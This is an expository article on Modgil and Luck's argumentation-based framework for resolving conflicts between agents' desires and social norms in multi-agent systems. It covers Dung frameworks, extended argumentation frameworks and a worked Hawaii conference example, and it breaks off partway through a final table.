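# Sanjay Modgil and Michael Luck on resolving conflicts between desires and norms by argumentation

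## Norms, rewards and punishments in Luck's model of agents

A multi-agent system consists of computer programs, called agents, that pursue goals without step-by-step human control and interact with one another. In an open system, the agents come from different designers and represent different users, and nobody can count on them to cooperate. Designers therefore borrow norms from human societies. A norm is a rule of the agents' society about what certain agents ought to bring about, often backed by rewards or punishments. It may conflict with a desire, which in this literature means an individual agent's own goal. In 2008, Sanjay Modgil and Michael Luck, two computer scientists at King's College London, proposed a formal framework in which agents resolve such conflicts by argumentation.

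Modgil and Luck, in *Argumentation based Resolution of Conflicts Between Desires and Normative Goals*, object to two simpler arrangements. In the first, each agent decides alone whether to comply with a norm. The system may then work worse, since fulfilling a norm can benefit the whole system. In the second, agents acting for the system enforce every norm rigidly. That may do for a closed system that never changes, but in an open one it may block a desire for no good reason, for example because the enforcers hold false beliefs about the circumstances. Designers also cannot foresee every situation in which compliance fails to serve the system, or in which a punishment is too weak to motivate compliance. An agent might then reasonably reply that its own goal serves the system better than compliance would, or that the goal is worth the punishment. Modgil and Luck use arguments about preferences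 between arguments so that other agents can evaluate that reply.

In a footnote, Modgil and Luck describe their view of motivation as externalist. Unlike internalists, who hold that a norm motivates by itself, they hold that something else the agent cares about must motivate it, which is why rewards and punishments matter so much in what follows.

Modgil and Luck presented the paper on 12 May 2008 in Estoril, Portugal, at ArgMAS, a workshop on argumentation in multi-agent systems. Springer published it in the workshop volume, which bears a 2009 copyright, so citations give either year. A version by Modgil and Luck (2009) also appeared in the proceedings of a Dagstuhl seminar on normative multi-agent systems. The work was partly funded by CONTRACT, a European Union project on electronic contracts between businesses' software. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, CONTRACT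 aimed to develop formal models and practical tools for contracts that software could set up and manage while running. *Electronic Business Contracts between Services*, a chapter Luck and Modgil wrote with Miles, Oren and others, treats a contract much like a norm, as a source of restrictions and compulsions on what a software service does.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Modgil and Luck assume BDI agents, which have beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is an agent's internal record of something about itself or its surroundings. It can be false, and it lasts until new information contradicts it. Desires are states of the world that the agent wants to bring about, and an agent may have more of them than it can pursue. An intention is a goal that the agent has committed to achieving.

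In the 2008 version, each agent has three stores: a belief base of facts and rules, an intention base, and a goal base of rules that derive goals from beliefs and current intentions. For example, an agent that intends to walk to work and believes it will rain might derive the desire to have an umbrella. Once the agent adopts a goal as an intention, it keeps the intention until a plan realises it.

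This scheme does not cover other agents' demands, so for those Modgil and Luck used a framework that Luck had helped build before he came to King's.

### Why an autonomous agent would comply

Fabiola López y López developed most of that framework in her doctoral thesis, *Social Power and Norms* (University of Southampton, 2003), which Luck supervised. She, Luck and Mark d'Inverno presented the whole framework as *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems* at a symposium in Hatfield, England, in April 2005. They published a journal version in 2006, the one Modgil and Luck cite, and a Dagstuhl version in 2007. They wrote their definitions in Z, a specification language based on set theory and first-order logic, because existing tools can check Z specifications and existing methods help programmers turn them into code.

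They objected that earlier researchers described agents as autonomous but assumed the agents would adopt norms and obey authorities, without explaining why a program that works for its own goals should do either.

López y López and colleagues base their answer on an older account of agency by Luck and d'Inverno, the SMART framework. In SMART, anything that can achieve goals counts as an agent, but an autonomous agent also has motivations, which are preferences that explain why it pursues its goals and affect which ones it adopts and puts first. López y López gave each motivation a numerical intensity that rises and falls with the agent's beliefs. The importance of a goal is the intensity of the strongest motivation behind it, and the importance of a set of goals is that of its most important member. When a norm conflicts with an agent's own goals, the agent uses these numbers to weigh what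 it would lose by complying against what it would lose through punishment.

### What a norm contains

López y López and colleagues use the same seven-component structure for obligations, prohibitions, social commitments and social codes. One of their examples is the duty of students to pay for university accommodation. The details in the right-hand column are invented to fill out the example.

| Component | Content | Hall fees |
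|---|---|---|
| Normative goals | States that the norm requires | The university has received the term's fee |
| Addressees | Agents responsible for achieving them | Students living in the hall |
| Beneficiaries | Agents that gain if the addressees comply | The university |
| Context | Circumstances in which the norm applies | Term has begun |
| Exceptions | Circumstances that give addressees immunity from punishment | The student is in hospital |
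| Rewards | Goals that other agents achieve for those who comply | Early choice of next year's room |
| Punishments | Goals that other agents achieve against those who do not | Loss of the room |

A norm must have at least one normative goal, at least one addressee and a context. Rewards and punishments are optional. The context must not overlap with the exceptions, nor the rewards with the punishments. The 2006 article prints both conditions with the wrong sign, but the explanation beside them is clear. A norm prescribes a goal but does not specify the action, so the student may pay by any means that gets the fee to the university.

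Rewards and punishments are also goals, but other agents must achieve them, so further norms are needed. An enforcement norm takes effect when an addressee violates another norm, and its normative goals must include all the punishments attached to the violated norm. For example, if one norm requires students to pay their fees, a second specifies what the hall manager must do about a student who refuses. Reward norms work the same way, but take effect when an addressee complies. Agents addressed by enforcement norms are called defenders, and those addressed by reward norms are called promoters. The 2008 paper calls both enforcement agents.

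López y López and colleagues point out that if anyone could punish, an offender might suffer several punishments for one offence, and selfish agents might demand unjust ones. A defender's authority therefore comes from the enforcement norm and is limited to what that norm covers. This can lead to a regress, since a defender who fails to punish has also violated a norm, and someone must have the job of punishing that violation. The model permits such chains to be any length, and whoever writes the norms decides where they end.

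### From adopting a norm to acting on it

An agent deals with a norm in three separate processes. The first is adoption, in which the agent accepts that the norm applies to it. The agent must recognise itself as an addressee, must not have adopted the norm already, and must see that a recognised authority issued it. For the adoption to be autonomous, the agent must also have reasons to stay in the society, chiefly that it can still achieve its important goals there.

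After adopting a norm, the agent still deliberates about whether to obey it. It first picks out its active norms, which are those whose context matches its beliefs and to which it believes no exception applies. It then classes each active norm as conflicting if compliance would hinder any of its current goals, and as non-conflicting otherwise. Finally, it accepts or rejects each one.

In the thesis, one goal benefits another if it is a step towards it, as buying a flight ticket is a step towards a holiday. A goal hinders another if it conflicts with any step towards it. A punishment therefore works only if it hinders something the agent wants, and a reward only if it benefits something the agent wants. López y López gives the example of a mother who promises her son a spinach pie for cleaning his room, which has no effect if he dislikes spinach.

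How the agent chooses between accepting and rejecting depends on its strategy. The 2005 and 2006 papers set out one in full, the "pressured" strategy, in which an agent complies only when punishment threatens one of its goals. There are four cases:

1. The norm conflicts with none of the agent's goals, and the punishment would hinder some of them. The agent complies.
2. The norm conflicts with none of the agent's goals, and the punishment would hinder none either. The agent rejects the norm.
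3. The norm conflicts with some goals, but the punishment would hinder more important ones. The agent complies.
4. The norm conflicts with some goals, and these matter more than anything that the punishment would hinder. The agent rejects the norm and takes the punishment.

Case 2 is a little surprising because the agent refuses to comply even though it would not have to give up any of its goals. Under this strategy, only a threat counts as a reason to comply.

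For conflicting norms the rule fits on one line. Write $H_N$ for the goals that the norm would hinder and $H_P$ for the goals that the punishment would hinder. The agent complies if and only if

$$importance(H_P) > importance(H_N).$$

Under the formal definition, the agent rejects the norm when there is a tie. The verbal statement of the four cases does not cover ties, and the accompanying diagram allows both answers.

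López y López mentions an agent whose duty to pay taxes hinders its goal of a holiday abroad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent wants the holiday (importance 6), wants to keep its flat (8), and would also like a new laptop (5) and a concert ticket (4). Paying the tax would hinder only the holiday, so $importance(H_N) = 6$. If the fine for not paying is so large that the agent would lose the flat, then $importance(H_P) = 8$, and it pays. If the fine would rule out only the laptop and the concert ticket, then $importance(H_P) = 5$, the higher of their two values, and the agent goes on holiday instead of paying.

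That second verdict depends on how the agent measures a set of goals. If it had added the values of the laptop and the concert, it would have got 9 and paid the tax. López y López considers using the sum and says either measure would serve her purposes, since she needs only some way of comparing sets. But for a designer who wants to know whether a given fine will work, the choice of measure can change the answer.

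The last process, compliance, updates the agent's goals to fit what it has decided:

$$goals' = (goals \cup N) \setminus (H_N \cup B \cup H_P)$$

Here $N$ contains the normative goals of the accepted norms, $H_N$ the goals that these hinder, $B$ the goals that the rewards for compliance benefit, and $H_P$ the goals that the punishments for rejected norms hinder. The agent that pays its tax adds the goal "tax paid" and drops the holiday, while the one that refuses keeps the holiday but drops the laptop and the concert. The update also removes the goals in $B$, since a promoter will now take care of them. It is rather crude, because it removes every hindered goal, even though López y López says elsewhere in the thesis that an agent may find another way to achieve such a goal.

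### What happens to a society of such agents

The pressured strategy is one of nine in the thesis. Others include those of "social" agents, which always comply, and "rebellious" agents, which never do. An "opportunistic" agent considers rewards the way a pressured agent considers punishments, and López y López combined these two strategies into a "selfish" agent. She also simulated societies of these types. Each test ran for 500 steps with ten goals and ten norms, and she varied the share of norms that conflicted with the agents' goals from none to all.

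In societies where all members followed the same strategy, rebellious agents achieved the fewest of their own goals, because nobody met the obligations that would have helped anyone else. Social agents did better than selfish ones. In mixed societies, however, rebellious agents always achieved more of their goals than the social or selfish agents around them, benefiting from norms that the others kept. This gives only modest support to Modgil and Luck's initial worry that purely individual decisions about compliance can harm the system, since the simulation generated punishments at random, and many of them may not have affected any of the offender's goals.

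### What the model takes as given

The simulated society applied every punishment and paid every reward, as the framework assumes. López y López and colleagues say they make this assumption for simplicity and concede that real offenders may escape punishment. A pressured agent therefore does not take the probability of punishment into account. If it did, an even chance of escaping the large fine in the invented tax case might reduce the weight of the flat from 8 to 4, below the holiday's 6, and the agent would stop paying. Other researchers had already built models around the probability that a defender catches the offender, but López y López and colleagues set these aside as too specific. The thesis comes closer to addressing the problem with another strategy, "reasoned imitation", in which an agent that sees a violation go unpunished also rejects the norm.

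The model also takes the importance function as given. Its values come from the agent's own motivations, and no other agent can dispute them. A tax collector who thinks that the agent overrates its holiday or has misjudged the fine's effect can punish the agent but has no way to challenge its valuation. The agent also uses its own beliefs to decide whether a norm is active or an exception applies, and other agents cannot dispute those either. An offender cannot contest a punishment by showing that the defender has the facts wrong, because the formal definition of an agent's state requires the offender to give up whatever goals the punishment hinders.

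## Arguments that express preferences between other arguments

In López y López's model, an agent privately weighs norms against its own goals. Other agents can challenge that weighing only if agents can argue for and against the claim that one thing matters more than another. Modgil and Luck therefore used a formalism that Modgil introduced in 2007 and set out in full in *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks* (2009). It extends a theory by Phan Minh Dung, a computer scientist then at the Asian Institute of Technology in Bangkok.

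### Dung's argumentation frameworks

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, starts from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". His example is a quarrel between a man and a woman whose countries are at war. The man says her government is blocking negotiations by not recognising his. She replies that his government does not recognise hers either. He answers that her government is a terrorist one, which would justify not recognising it, and he wins if the exchange stops there.

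Dung reduces such exchanges to a pair $(Args, \mathcal{R})$, where $Args$ is a set of arguments and $\mathcal{R} \subseteq Args \times Args$ is a set of attacks. Writing $(A,B) \in \mathcal{R}$ means that $A$ attacks $B$. The theory ignores what an argument says and considers only which arguments it attacks and which attack it. For any set $S$ of arguments:

- $S$ is conflict-free if no member of $S$ attacks a member of $S$.
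- An argument $A$ is acceptable with respect to $S$ if, for every argument $B$ that attacks $A$, some member of $S$ attacks $B$.
- $S$ is admissible if it is conflict-free and all its members are acceptable with respect to it.
- $S$ is a preferred extension if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.

Modgil and Luck call an argument justified if it belongs to every preferred extension. In the quarrel, the first two arguments attack each other and the third attacks the second. The only preferred extension contains the first and third arguments, so both are justified.

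Many disputes remain unresolved. In a stock example, one argument is that Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and another is that he is not a pacifist because he is a Republican. The arguments attack each other, each forms a preferred extension by itself, and neither is justified.

### Why a fixed ranking is not enough

Ranking the arguments can break such a tie. An attack then succeeds, and counts as a defeat, unless its target ranks above the attacker. Preference-based frameworks take a ranking of the arguments as given. Value-based frameworks assign each argument a value it promotes, such as equality or enterprise, and take an audience's ranking of those values as given.

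*Metalevel Argumentation*, a 2009 technical report by Modgil and Bench-Capon, gives the example of two witnesses. Tweedledum says he saw Alice playing croquet. Tweedledee, who contradicts his brother on principle, says she was not. Anyone who knows the brothers will rank Tweedledum's evidence higher, so Tweedledee's attack fails and only one extension remains.

This works as long as everyone accepts the ranking. If another listener trusts Tweedledee more, the ranking is reversed, and so is the verdict. The framework provides no way to choose between the two rankings, because they come from outside it. An agent that breaks a norm and the agent that wants to punish it may well disagree about how much the punishment matters. They need to be able to give reasons for their rankings and attack each other's reasons.

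### Attacks on attacks

Modgil treats preferences as arguments. An extended argumentation framework (EAF) is a triple $(Args, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{D})$. The first two are the same as Dung's, and $\mathcal{D} \subseteq Args \times \mathcal{R}$ contains attacks on attacks. If $(C,(B,A)) \in \mathcal{D}$, then $C$ attacks $B$'s attack on $A$. Modgil reads $C$ as the claim that $A$ is preferred to $B$. $C$ does not attack $B$ itself, which may be a good argument.

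An EAF must also meet one condition:

$$\text{if } (C,(B,A)) \in \mathcal{D} \text{ and } (D,(A,B)) \in \mathcal{D}, \text{ then } (C,D), (D,C) \in \mathcal{R}.$$

Here $C$ expresses a preference for $A$ over $B$, and $D$ expresses the opposite preference. These preferences contradict each other, so $C$ and $D$ must attack each other.

Whether an attack succeeds now depends on which preference arguments one has already accepted. Modgil therefore defines defeat relative to a set $S$:

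$$A \to^S B \iff (A,B) \in \mathcal{R} \text{ and there is no } D \in S \text{ with } (D,(A,B)) \in \mathcal{D}.$$

Modgil and Luck illustrate this with two agents who disagree about the weather in Hawaii. One agent puts forward $A$ and $C$, and the other puts forward $B$, $D$ and $E$.

| Argument added | New attacks | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|
| $A$: the BBC forecasts cool weather | None | $\{A\}$ |
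| $B$: CNN forecasts hot weather | $A$ and $B$ attack each other | $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ |
| $C$: the BBC is more trustworthy than CNN | $C$ attacks $B$'s attack on $A$ | $\{A, C\}$ |
| $D$: statistics show that CNN is more accurate | $D$ attacks $A$'s attack on $B$; $C$ and $D$ attack each other | $\{A, C\}$ and $\{B, D\}$ |
| $E$: comparing statistics is more rigorous than trusting one's instincts | $E$ attacks $C$'s attack on $D$ | $\{B, D, E\}$ |

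When $A$ is the only argument, cool weather is justified. Adding $B$ produces a tie like the one about Nixon. $C$ breaks the tie in favour of the BBC, because $A$ still defeats $B$ but $B$ no longer defeats $A$. $D$ restores the tie one level up, where the agents now disagree about which broadcaster to prefer. $E$ settles that disagreement, because $D$ now defeats $C$ and $C$ cannot defeat $D$. With $C$ defeated, $B$'s attack on $A$ succeeds again, while $D$ blocks $A$'s attack on $B$. Hot weather is therefore justified, although $C$, $D$ and $E$ add no evidence about the weather.

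### Protecting a defence

Dung's test for acceptability must be modified to handle attacks on attacks. Suppose the agents have reached $C$, and consider the set $\{B\}$. $A$ defeats $B$, but $B$ attacks $A$ in return, and nothing in $\{B\}$ blocks that attack. By Dung's test, $B$ would be acceptable with respect to $\{B\}$. So would $C$, because nothing attacks it. But adding $C$ to the set blocks $B$'s attack on $A$, which leaves $B$ without a defence.

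This would violate what Dung calls the fundamental lemma. If two arguments are acceptable with respect to an admissible set, then adding one of them must leave the set admissible and the other argument acceptable. To preserve the lemma, Modgil requires $S$ to defend its defeats as well as its members. A reinstatement set for a defeat $X \to^S Y$ is a set $R_S$ of defeats by members of $S$ such that:

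1. $X \to^S Y$ is in $R_S$;
2. for every $V \to^S W$ in $R_S$ and every argument $W'$ with $(W',(V,W)) \in \mathcal{D}$, there is some $V' \to^S W'$ in $R_S$.

In other words, if any argument in the framework attacks one of these defeats, $S$ must defeat that argument and protect the new defeat in the same way. An argument $X$ is acceptable with respect to $S$ if, for every $Y$ with $Y \to^S X$, some $Z \in S$ defeats $Y$ and has a reinstatement set for doing so. $B$ is no longer acceptable with respect to $\{B\}$, since $\{B\}$ cannot defeat $C$. Admissible sets and preferred extensions are then defined as in Dung's theory, except that the definition of conflict-freeness also changes.

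### When an argument can stand beside its attacker

The direct attacks between arguments in the weather example are all mutual, but some attacks go only one way. Modgil and Bench-Capon imagine someone arguing for a meal at a restaurant because the food is good. The objection that the restaurant is too expensive attacks this argument, but the argument doesn't attack the objection, because good food doesn't show that the restaurant is cheap. A third argument, that good food matters more than saving money, would block the objection's attack. Neither of the first two arguments would then defeat the other, and a diner could accept both by going to the restaurant and admitting that it is expensive.

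The EAF definition of conflict-freeness permits this. A set $S$ is conflict-free if and only if, for all $A, B \in S$,

$$(A,B) \in \mathcal{R} \implies (B,A) \notin \mathcal{R} \text{ and there is some } D \in S \text{ with } (D,(A,B)) \in \mathcal{D}.$$

Two arguments that attack each other can never belong to the same conflict-free set, whatever preferences it contains. If only one attacks the other, both can belong to the set, provided it also contains a preference argument that blocks the attack. Modgil and Bench-Capon say that accepting both suits arguments about what to do, but warn that it would be wrong for arguments about what is true if it led to incompatible conclusions. Modgil and Luck need to allow it for punishments, since an agent may accept that it will be punished and still pursue its desire.

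### What later work established

Some of Dung's results also hold for EAFs. Every EAF has at least one preferred extension, and every admissible set is part of one. But Dunne, Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Computation in Extended Argumentation Frameworks* (2010), list five basic properties of Dung's frameworks and report that only the fundamental lemma holds for all EAFs. For example, an argument acceptable with respect to one set may not be acceptable with respect to a larger one. They also corrected a claim in Modgil's 2009 article that every stable extension (a conflict-free set that defeats every argument outside it) is preferred. Dung had pointed out to them that in an EAF a larger admissible set may contain a stable extension.

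Dunne and colleagues gave an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether an argument in an EAF is acceptable with respect to a set, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of arguments. Finding out whether an argument is justified is much harder, but no harder in the worst case than in Dung's frameworks. Adding a preference argument to a set in an EAF can sometimes remove a conflict within the set, which adding arguments never does in Dung's frameworks. This makes it harder to decide whether any additions would make a given set conflict-free. That problem is NP-complete for EAFs, so probably no fast general method exists, although the corresponding problem for value-based frameworks takes only polynomial time.

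Some of the odd behaviour disappears in hierarchical EAFs. Their arguments are divided into levels. Arguments attack only arguments on their own level, and attacks on attacks come only from the level above. The weather example is hierarchical, with $A$ and $B$ on the lowest level, $C$ and $D$ on the next, and $E$ at the top. In a hierarchical EAF, an argument that is acceptable with respect to a conflict-free set remains acceptable with respect to any larger conflict-free set that contains it.

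A hierarchical EAF can also be turned into an ordinary Dung framework. Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation* (2008), replace each attack of $A$ on $B$ with a chain of three:

$$A \;\to\; \text{“}A \text{ is not acceptable”} \;\to\; \text{“}A \text{ defeats } B\text{”} \;\to\; B$$

A preference for $B$ over $A$ then becomes an ordinary attack on the argument "$A$ defeats $B$". Modgil and Bench-Capon proved that this rewriting leaves the same original arguments justified, so software and proof methods for Dung's frameworks can be used on hierarchical EAFs. This result does not extend to every EAF. In *Understanding the Abstract Dialectical Framework*, Polberg (2016) found that a wider range of EAFs can be translated into abstract dialectical frameworks, a more general formalism in which each argument has its own condition for acceptance.

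EAFs, like Dung's frameworks, do not specify the internal structure of arguments. *Reasoning about Preferences in Structured Extended Argumentation Frameworks* (Modgil and Prakken, 2010) adds this structure to hierarchical EAFs by building arguments from premises and rules. A preference may then depend on several arguments. For example, if an argument uses rules $r_1$ and $r_2$ and its opponent uses $r_3$, it may take one argument to show that $r_1$ outranks $r_3$ and another to show that $r_2$ does. Modgil and Prakken therefore let a set of arguments jointly attack an attack. They dropped two of the original requirements, that arguments for contrary preferences attack each other and that conflict-free sets exclude mutual attackers. They proved that, under some assumptions about the rules and preferences, the conclusions in an extension never contradict one another.

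Modgil later dropped this treatment of one-way attacks. In *Revisiting Preferences and Argumentation*, Modgil and Prakken (2011) use attacks to decide whether a set of arguments is conflict-free, and use defeats only to decide which arguments are acceptable. Under that rule, the diner could no longer accept both the argument for going to the restaurant and the objection that attacks it, however much the diner prefers good food to saving money.

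### A rival with no limit on levels

In an EAF, an argument can attack an attack on another argument, but not an attack on an attack. Baroni, Cerutti and colleagues removed this limit with a formalism called AFRA (Argumentation Framework with Recursive Attacks) in *Encompassing Attacks to Attacks in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2009). Their journal article, *AFRA* (2011), compares it with EAFs in detail.

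To show why the limit matters, Baroni and colleagues add an argument $F$ to the weather dispute: the BBC has recently changed its forecasting model, and no information about the new one is available, so the statistics no longer outweigh a personal opinion of the BBC. $F$ is an objection only to applying the general principle that statistics are more rigorous than instinct to this case. It is consistent with the principle itself and with the statistics favouring CNN. In AFRA, $F$ therefore attacks $E$'s attack on $C$'s attack on $D$, which leaves the dispute unresolved again. An EAF cannot represent $F$'s attack.

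An EAF can still reach the same result another way. Baroni and colleagues report a reviewer's suggestion, made about a similar example, to replace a general preference with a more specific one that the new information attacks directly. In the weather example, $E$ would become the claim that these particular statistics are a better guide than instinct, and $F$ would attack $E$. The EAF then has two preferred extensions, $\{A, C, F\}$ and $\{B, D, F\}$, so neither forecast is justified. Baroni and colleagues accept that this is a modelling choice and that recursive attacks are not strictly necessary, but they find recursive attacks more natural.

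Their objection to how EAFs behave is harder to answer by rephrasing an argument. They take an example from Modgil in which $L$ attacks $K$, $M$ attacks $L$, and $L$ also attacks $M$'s attack on $L$. The preferred extensions are $\{M, K\}$ and $\{M, L\}$. A cautious reasoner could use Dung's grounded extension, which starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and repeatedly adds whatever the set so far makes acceptable. In Dung's frameworks, the grounded extension contains only justified arguments. Here it is $\{M, K\}$, although $K$ is not in the preferred extension $\{M, L\}$. AFRA avoids the problem by allowing attacks themselves to be accepted or defeated, and its grounded extension for this example contains only $M$.

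Modgil and Bench-Capon responded to AFRA in *Metalevel Argumentation*, before the journal article appeared. They noted that AFRA's translation into a Dung framework turns attacks into arguments, much as their own rewriting does, and that their approach can also represent recursive attacks. They attributed the mismatch between non-hierarchical EAFs and the rewriting to different intuitions about what an attack is. They expected the two to agree whenever no attack directly or indirectly reinstates itself, as $L$'s attack does in the example above, but left the exact conditions to future work.

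## How a dispute between a desire and a norm is settled

Modgil and Luck split a dispute into two debates, each with its own EAF. The agents first argue about the beliefs behind each proposed goal, and then about which goals to pursue. In the running example, an agent, here called the traveller, intends to go to a conference in Hawaii. It wants to stay on Waikiki beach, but under a norm of its system, agents attending a conference should stay in a cheap hotel.

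### Beliefs first, goals second

Modgil and Luck settle disputes about beliefs first to rule out wishful thinking. A debate about which future to bring about should not influence what the agents believe about the present. The traveller, for example, wants to stay on the beach only if Hawaii will be hot. If the agents debated the forecast and the desire together, the appeal of the beach might count in favour of the warmer forecast.

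Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, had already given beliefs this priority for the same reason. BOID agents have obligations as well as beliefs, intentions and desires, and Modgil and Luck mention them as agents their framework could cover. Broersen and colleagues list a conflict close to the Hawaii case: an agent intends to go to a conference and would like to stay in a luxury hotel, but is obliged not to stay in one if it goes.

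An agent can build a belief argument only from its own beliefs. For a goal argument, it can also use its own goal rules and the intentions of any agent in the system. Enforcement agents need access to other agents' intentions because a threat works only against something that the other agent intends.

A goal argument enters the second debate only if it is "agreed", meaning that every belief in it that the agents have debated was found to be justified. Beliefs that nobody challenged don't have to meet this test.

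The first debate can therefore end a dispute early. In the weather example, the traveller's argument for hot weather won, but if a system agent had persuaded it that Hawaii would be cool, the traveller would not have proposed the beach and there would have been no conflict with the norm. The beliefs behind the system's threats can also be challenged. Suppose an enforcement agent plans to deny the traveller funding for a meeting in Leipzig because it believes the meeting is unrelated to a European Union project. If the traveller shows that the meeting is related to one, the enforcement agent cannot use that threat and has to look for another punishment.

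### How arguments for goals attack each other

Modgil and Luck define three relations. Let $A'$ be an argument for a goal and $\iota$ an intention.

- $conflicts(A', A)$ holds if the goals of $A'$ and $A$ are incompatible. In the simplest case, one goal is the negation of the other.
- $hinders(A', \iota)$ holds if the goal of $A'$ obstructs the intention $\iota$.
- $benefits(A', \iota)$ holds if the goal of $A'$ helps to achieve $\iota$.

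The general framework leaves the exact tests for these relations to whatever logic the agents use. It does specify the attacks that result, which Modgil and Luck call goal attacks. Suppose $A$ belongs to an agent with the set of intentions $I$, and $A'$ belongs to a different agent. Then:

- $A'$ and $A$ attack each other if $conflicts(A', A)$, or if $benefits(A', \iota)$ for some $\iota \in I$.
- $A'$ attacks $A$ if $hinders(A', \iota)$ for some $\iota \in I$.

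A conflict produces a two-way attack because the agent can adopt either goal but not both. The same is true of rewards, since an agent cannot pursue its desire and also collect a reward for complying with the norm that the desire violates.

A punishment is different because the agent can go to the beach and still lose its funding. The argument for the beach therefore does not attack the argument for denying the funding. The argument for denying the funding does attack the argument for the beach, but only indirectly, since a traveller without money for Leipzig can still stay on Waikiki. Modgil and Luck count this as an attack because, if it succeeds, the agent gives up its desire and complies. The attack goes only one way, so if a preference argument blocks it, the desire and the punishment can both stand.

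Preference arguments in the second debate must be belief arguments. Modgil and Luck do not defend this restriction separately, but it suits a claim such as "The beach matters more than the meeting", which compares two goals without proposing a third. The restriction also stops an agent from citing its commitment to a goal as evidence of how much the goal is worth.

### A version in logic programming

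To show that the framework can be made concrete, Modgil and Luck express it in a simplified form of a logic programming system that Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor published in 1997. Strict rules, written with $\rightarrow$, are beyond debate, while defeasible rules, written with $\Rightarrow$, can lose to other rules. An argument is a sequence of rules in which the earlier ones establish the conditions of the later ones. With the abbreviations written out, the traveller's goal rule is

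$$ga_1:\; temp(hawaii, hot) \land attend(traveller, conference, hawaii) \Rightarrow stay(traveller, waikiki).$$

The traveller's argument for the beach consists of this rule, the belief that Hawaii will be hot and the intention to attend the conference. Agents can also derive priorities between rules. For example,

$$gp_1 \prec ga_1$$

means that $ga_1$ has priority over $gp_1$, the rule from which an enforcement agent derives the goal of denying funding. An agent that accepts this priority prefers the argument for the beach to the argument for the punishment, because a comparison of two goal arguments looks only at the rules that yield their final claims.

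Strict rules connect each goal to whatever it affects. Under one rule, an agent in a cheap hotel in Hawaii is not staying on Waikiki, so the two goals conflict. This rule comes from the system's side, but because it is strict, the traveller cannot reply that it has found a cheap room on the beach. Under a second rule, an agent that is denied funding does not have funding. This contradicts the traveller's intention to have funding for Leipzig, so the denial is a hindrance. Under a third, an agent that receives a laptop has a laptop. The traveller intends to have one, so providing it is a benefit.

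### The dispute over the beach

Four agents take part: the traveller, a system agent that represents the norm, and two enforcement agents, one that punishes and one that rewards. Arguments labelled A are for goals, those labelled B are for preferences between goals, and those labelled C are for preferences between preferences.

| Argument | Put forward by | Claim | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
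| A1 | Traveller | Stay on Waikiki beach | A2 and A4 |
| A2 | Norm agent | Stay in a cheap hotel | A1 |
| B1 | Norm agent | The norm outranks the desire (social ordering) | A1's attack on A2; B2 |
| B2 | Traveller | The desire outranks the norm (selfish ordering) | A2's attack on A1; B1 |
| C1 | Traveller | The budget is high, so the selfish ordering takes precedence | B1's attack on B2 |
| A3 | Punishing agent | Deny funding for the Leipzig meeting | A1 |
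| B3 | Traveller | The beach outranks the punishment | A3's attack on A1 |
| A4 | Rewarding agent | Provide a laptop | A1 |
| B4 | Rewarding agent | The laptop outranks the beach | A1's attack on A4 |

For three points in the debate, Modgil and Luck state which goal arguments the preferred extension contains, but they do not list its other arguments. The full sets below follow from the definitions.

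The traveller has already persuaded a system agent that Hawaii will be hot, and it opens with A1, its argument for the beach. Nothing attacks A1, so the only preferred extension is $\{A1\}$.

**The cheap hotel (A2) and the social ordering (B1).** A2 by itself would produce a tie between $\{A1\}$ and $\{A2\}$, so the norm agent submits B1 with it. B1 blocks A1's attack on A2, so A2 defeats A1 and the preferred extension is $\{A2, B1\}$. If the debate ended here, the traveller would have to comply, although nobody has yet mentioned a punishment or a reward.

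The traveller answers with B2, a selfish ordering that gives the opposite ranking. B1 and B2 attack each other, which restores the tie between $\{A1, B2\}$ and $\{A2, B1\}$.

The words "social" and "selfish" match the usage of Broersen and colleagues, who call an agent social if its obligations override its desires and selfish if the reverse is true. (In López y López's thesis, a selfish agent is one that weighs up punishments and rewards.) A BOID agent's type determines whether its obligations or its desires prevail, whereas in the Hawaii dispute each ordering is a claim that another agent can attack.

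The traveller breaks the tie with argument C1, that the selfish ordering should take precedence over the social one because the large remaining project budget is an exceptional circumstance. C1 blocks B1's attack on B2, so B2 defeats B1. The preferred extension is $\{A1, B2, C1\}$, which means the traveller's desire prevails in the direct comparison with the norm.

The punishing agent has a rule to deny funding for any meeting an agent intends to attend, unless the meeting belongs to an EU project. The traveller intends to go to Leipzig, and the agents agree that the meeting there is not part of an EU project. This gives argument A3, that the traveller is denied funding. A3 defeats A1, and A1 does not attack A3, so the preferred extension becomes $\{A2, A3, B2, C1\}$.

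So A3 alone is enough to force compliance. B2 still blocks A2's attack on A1, and the traveller's view that its desire outranks the norm is still justified. But A3 now defeats A1, which defends A2.

The traveller replies with B3, which states that it would rather have the beach and lose the funding. Modgil and Luck suggest that it may have another source of money in mind, but B3 asserts the preference without representing any reasons for it. B3 blocks A3's attack on A1, so nothing defeats A1 any longer and A2 is no longer accepted. The preferred extension is $\{A1, A3, B2, B3, C1\}$. It contains both the beach and the punishment, so the traveller goes to Waikiki and accepts the loss of its funding.

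**The laptop (A4) and its sufficiency (B4).** The rewarding agent offers the traveller a laptop, which the traveller already intends to have. Because A4 and A1 attack each other, the offer by itself leads only to a tie between $\{A1, A3, B2, B3, C1\}$ and $\{A2, A3, A4, B2, B3, C1\}$. The rewarding agent adds B4, its belief that the traveller will prefer the laptop to the beach. B4 blocks A1's attack on A4. The traveller accepts this and the debate ends with the preferred extension

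$$\{A2, A3, A4, B2, B3, B4, C1\}.$$

All three of the traveller's preference arguments survive. The traveller books the cheap hotel because of the laptop, without conceding that the norm outranks its desire or that the punishment was worth avoiding.

The traveller could instead have answered B4 by claiming that the beach is worth more than the laptop. That claim and B4 would then have attacked each other, and the dispute would have returned to a tie in which neither the beach nor the cheap hotel is justified.

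### From justified arguments to intentions

When a debate about a desire ends, the agents update their intentions as follows:

1. If there is a justified argument for the desire, the agent adopts the desire as an intention. Enforcement agents adopt any punishment goals for which there are justified arguments.
2. If there is none, but there is a justified argument for a normative goal, the agent adopts the normative goal. Enforcement agents adopt any reward goals for which there are justified arguments.

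The next table applies this rule to the Hawaii dispute, supposing that the debate had ended at various points.

| Last argument submitted | Traveller adopts | Enforcement agents adopt |
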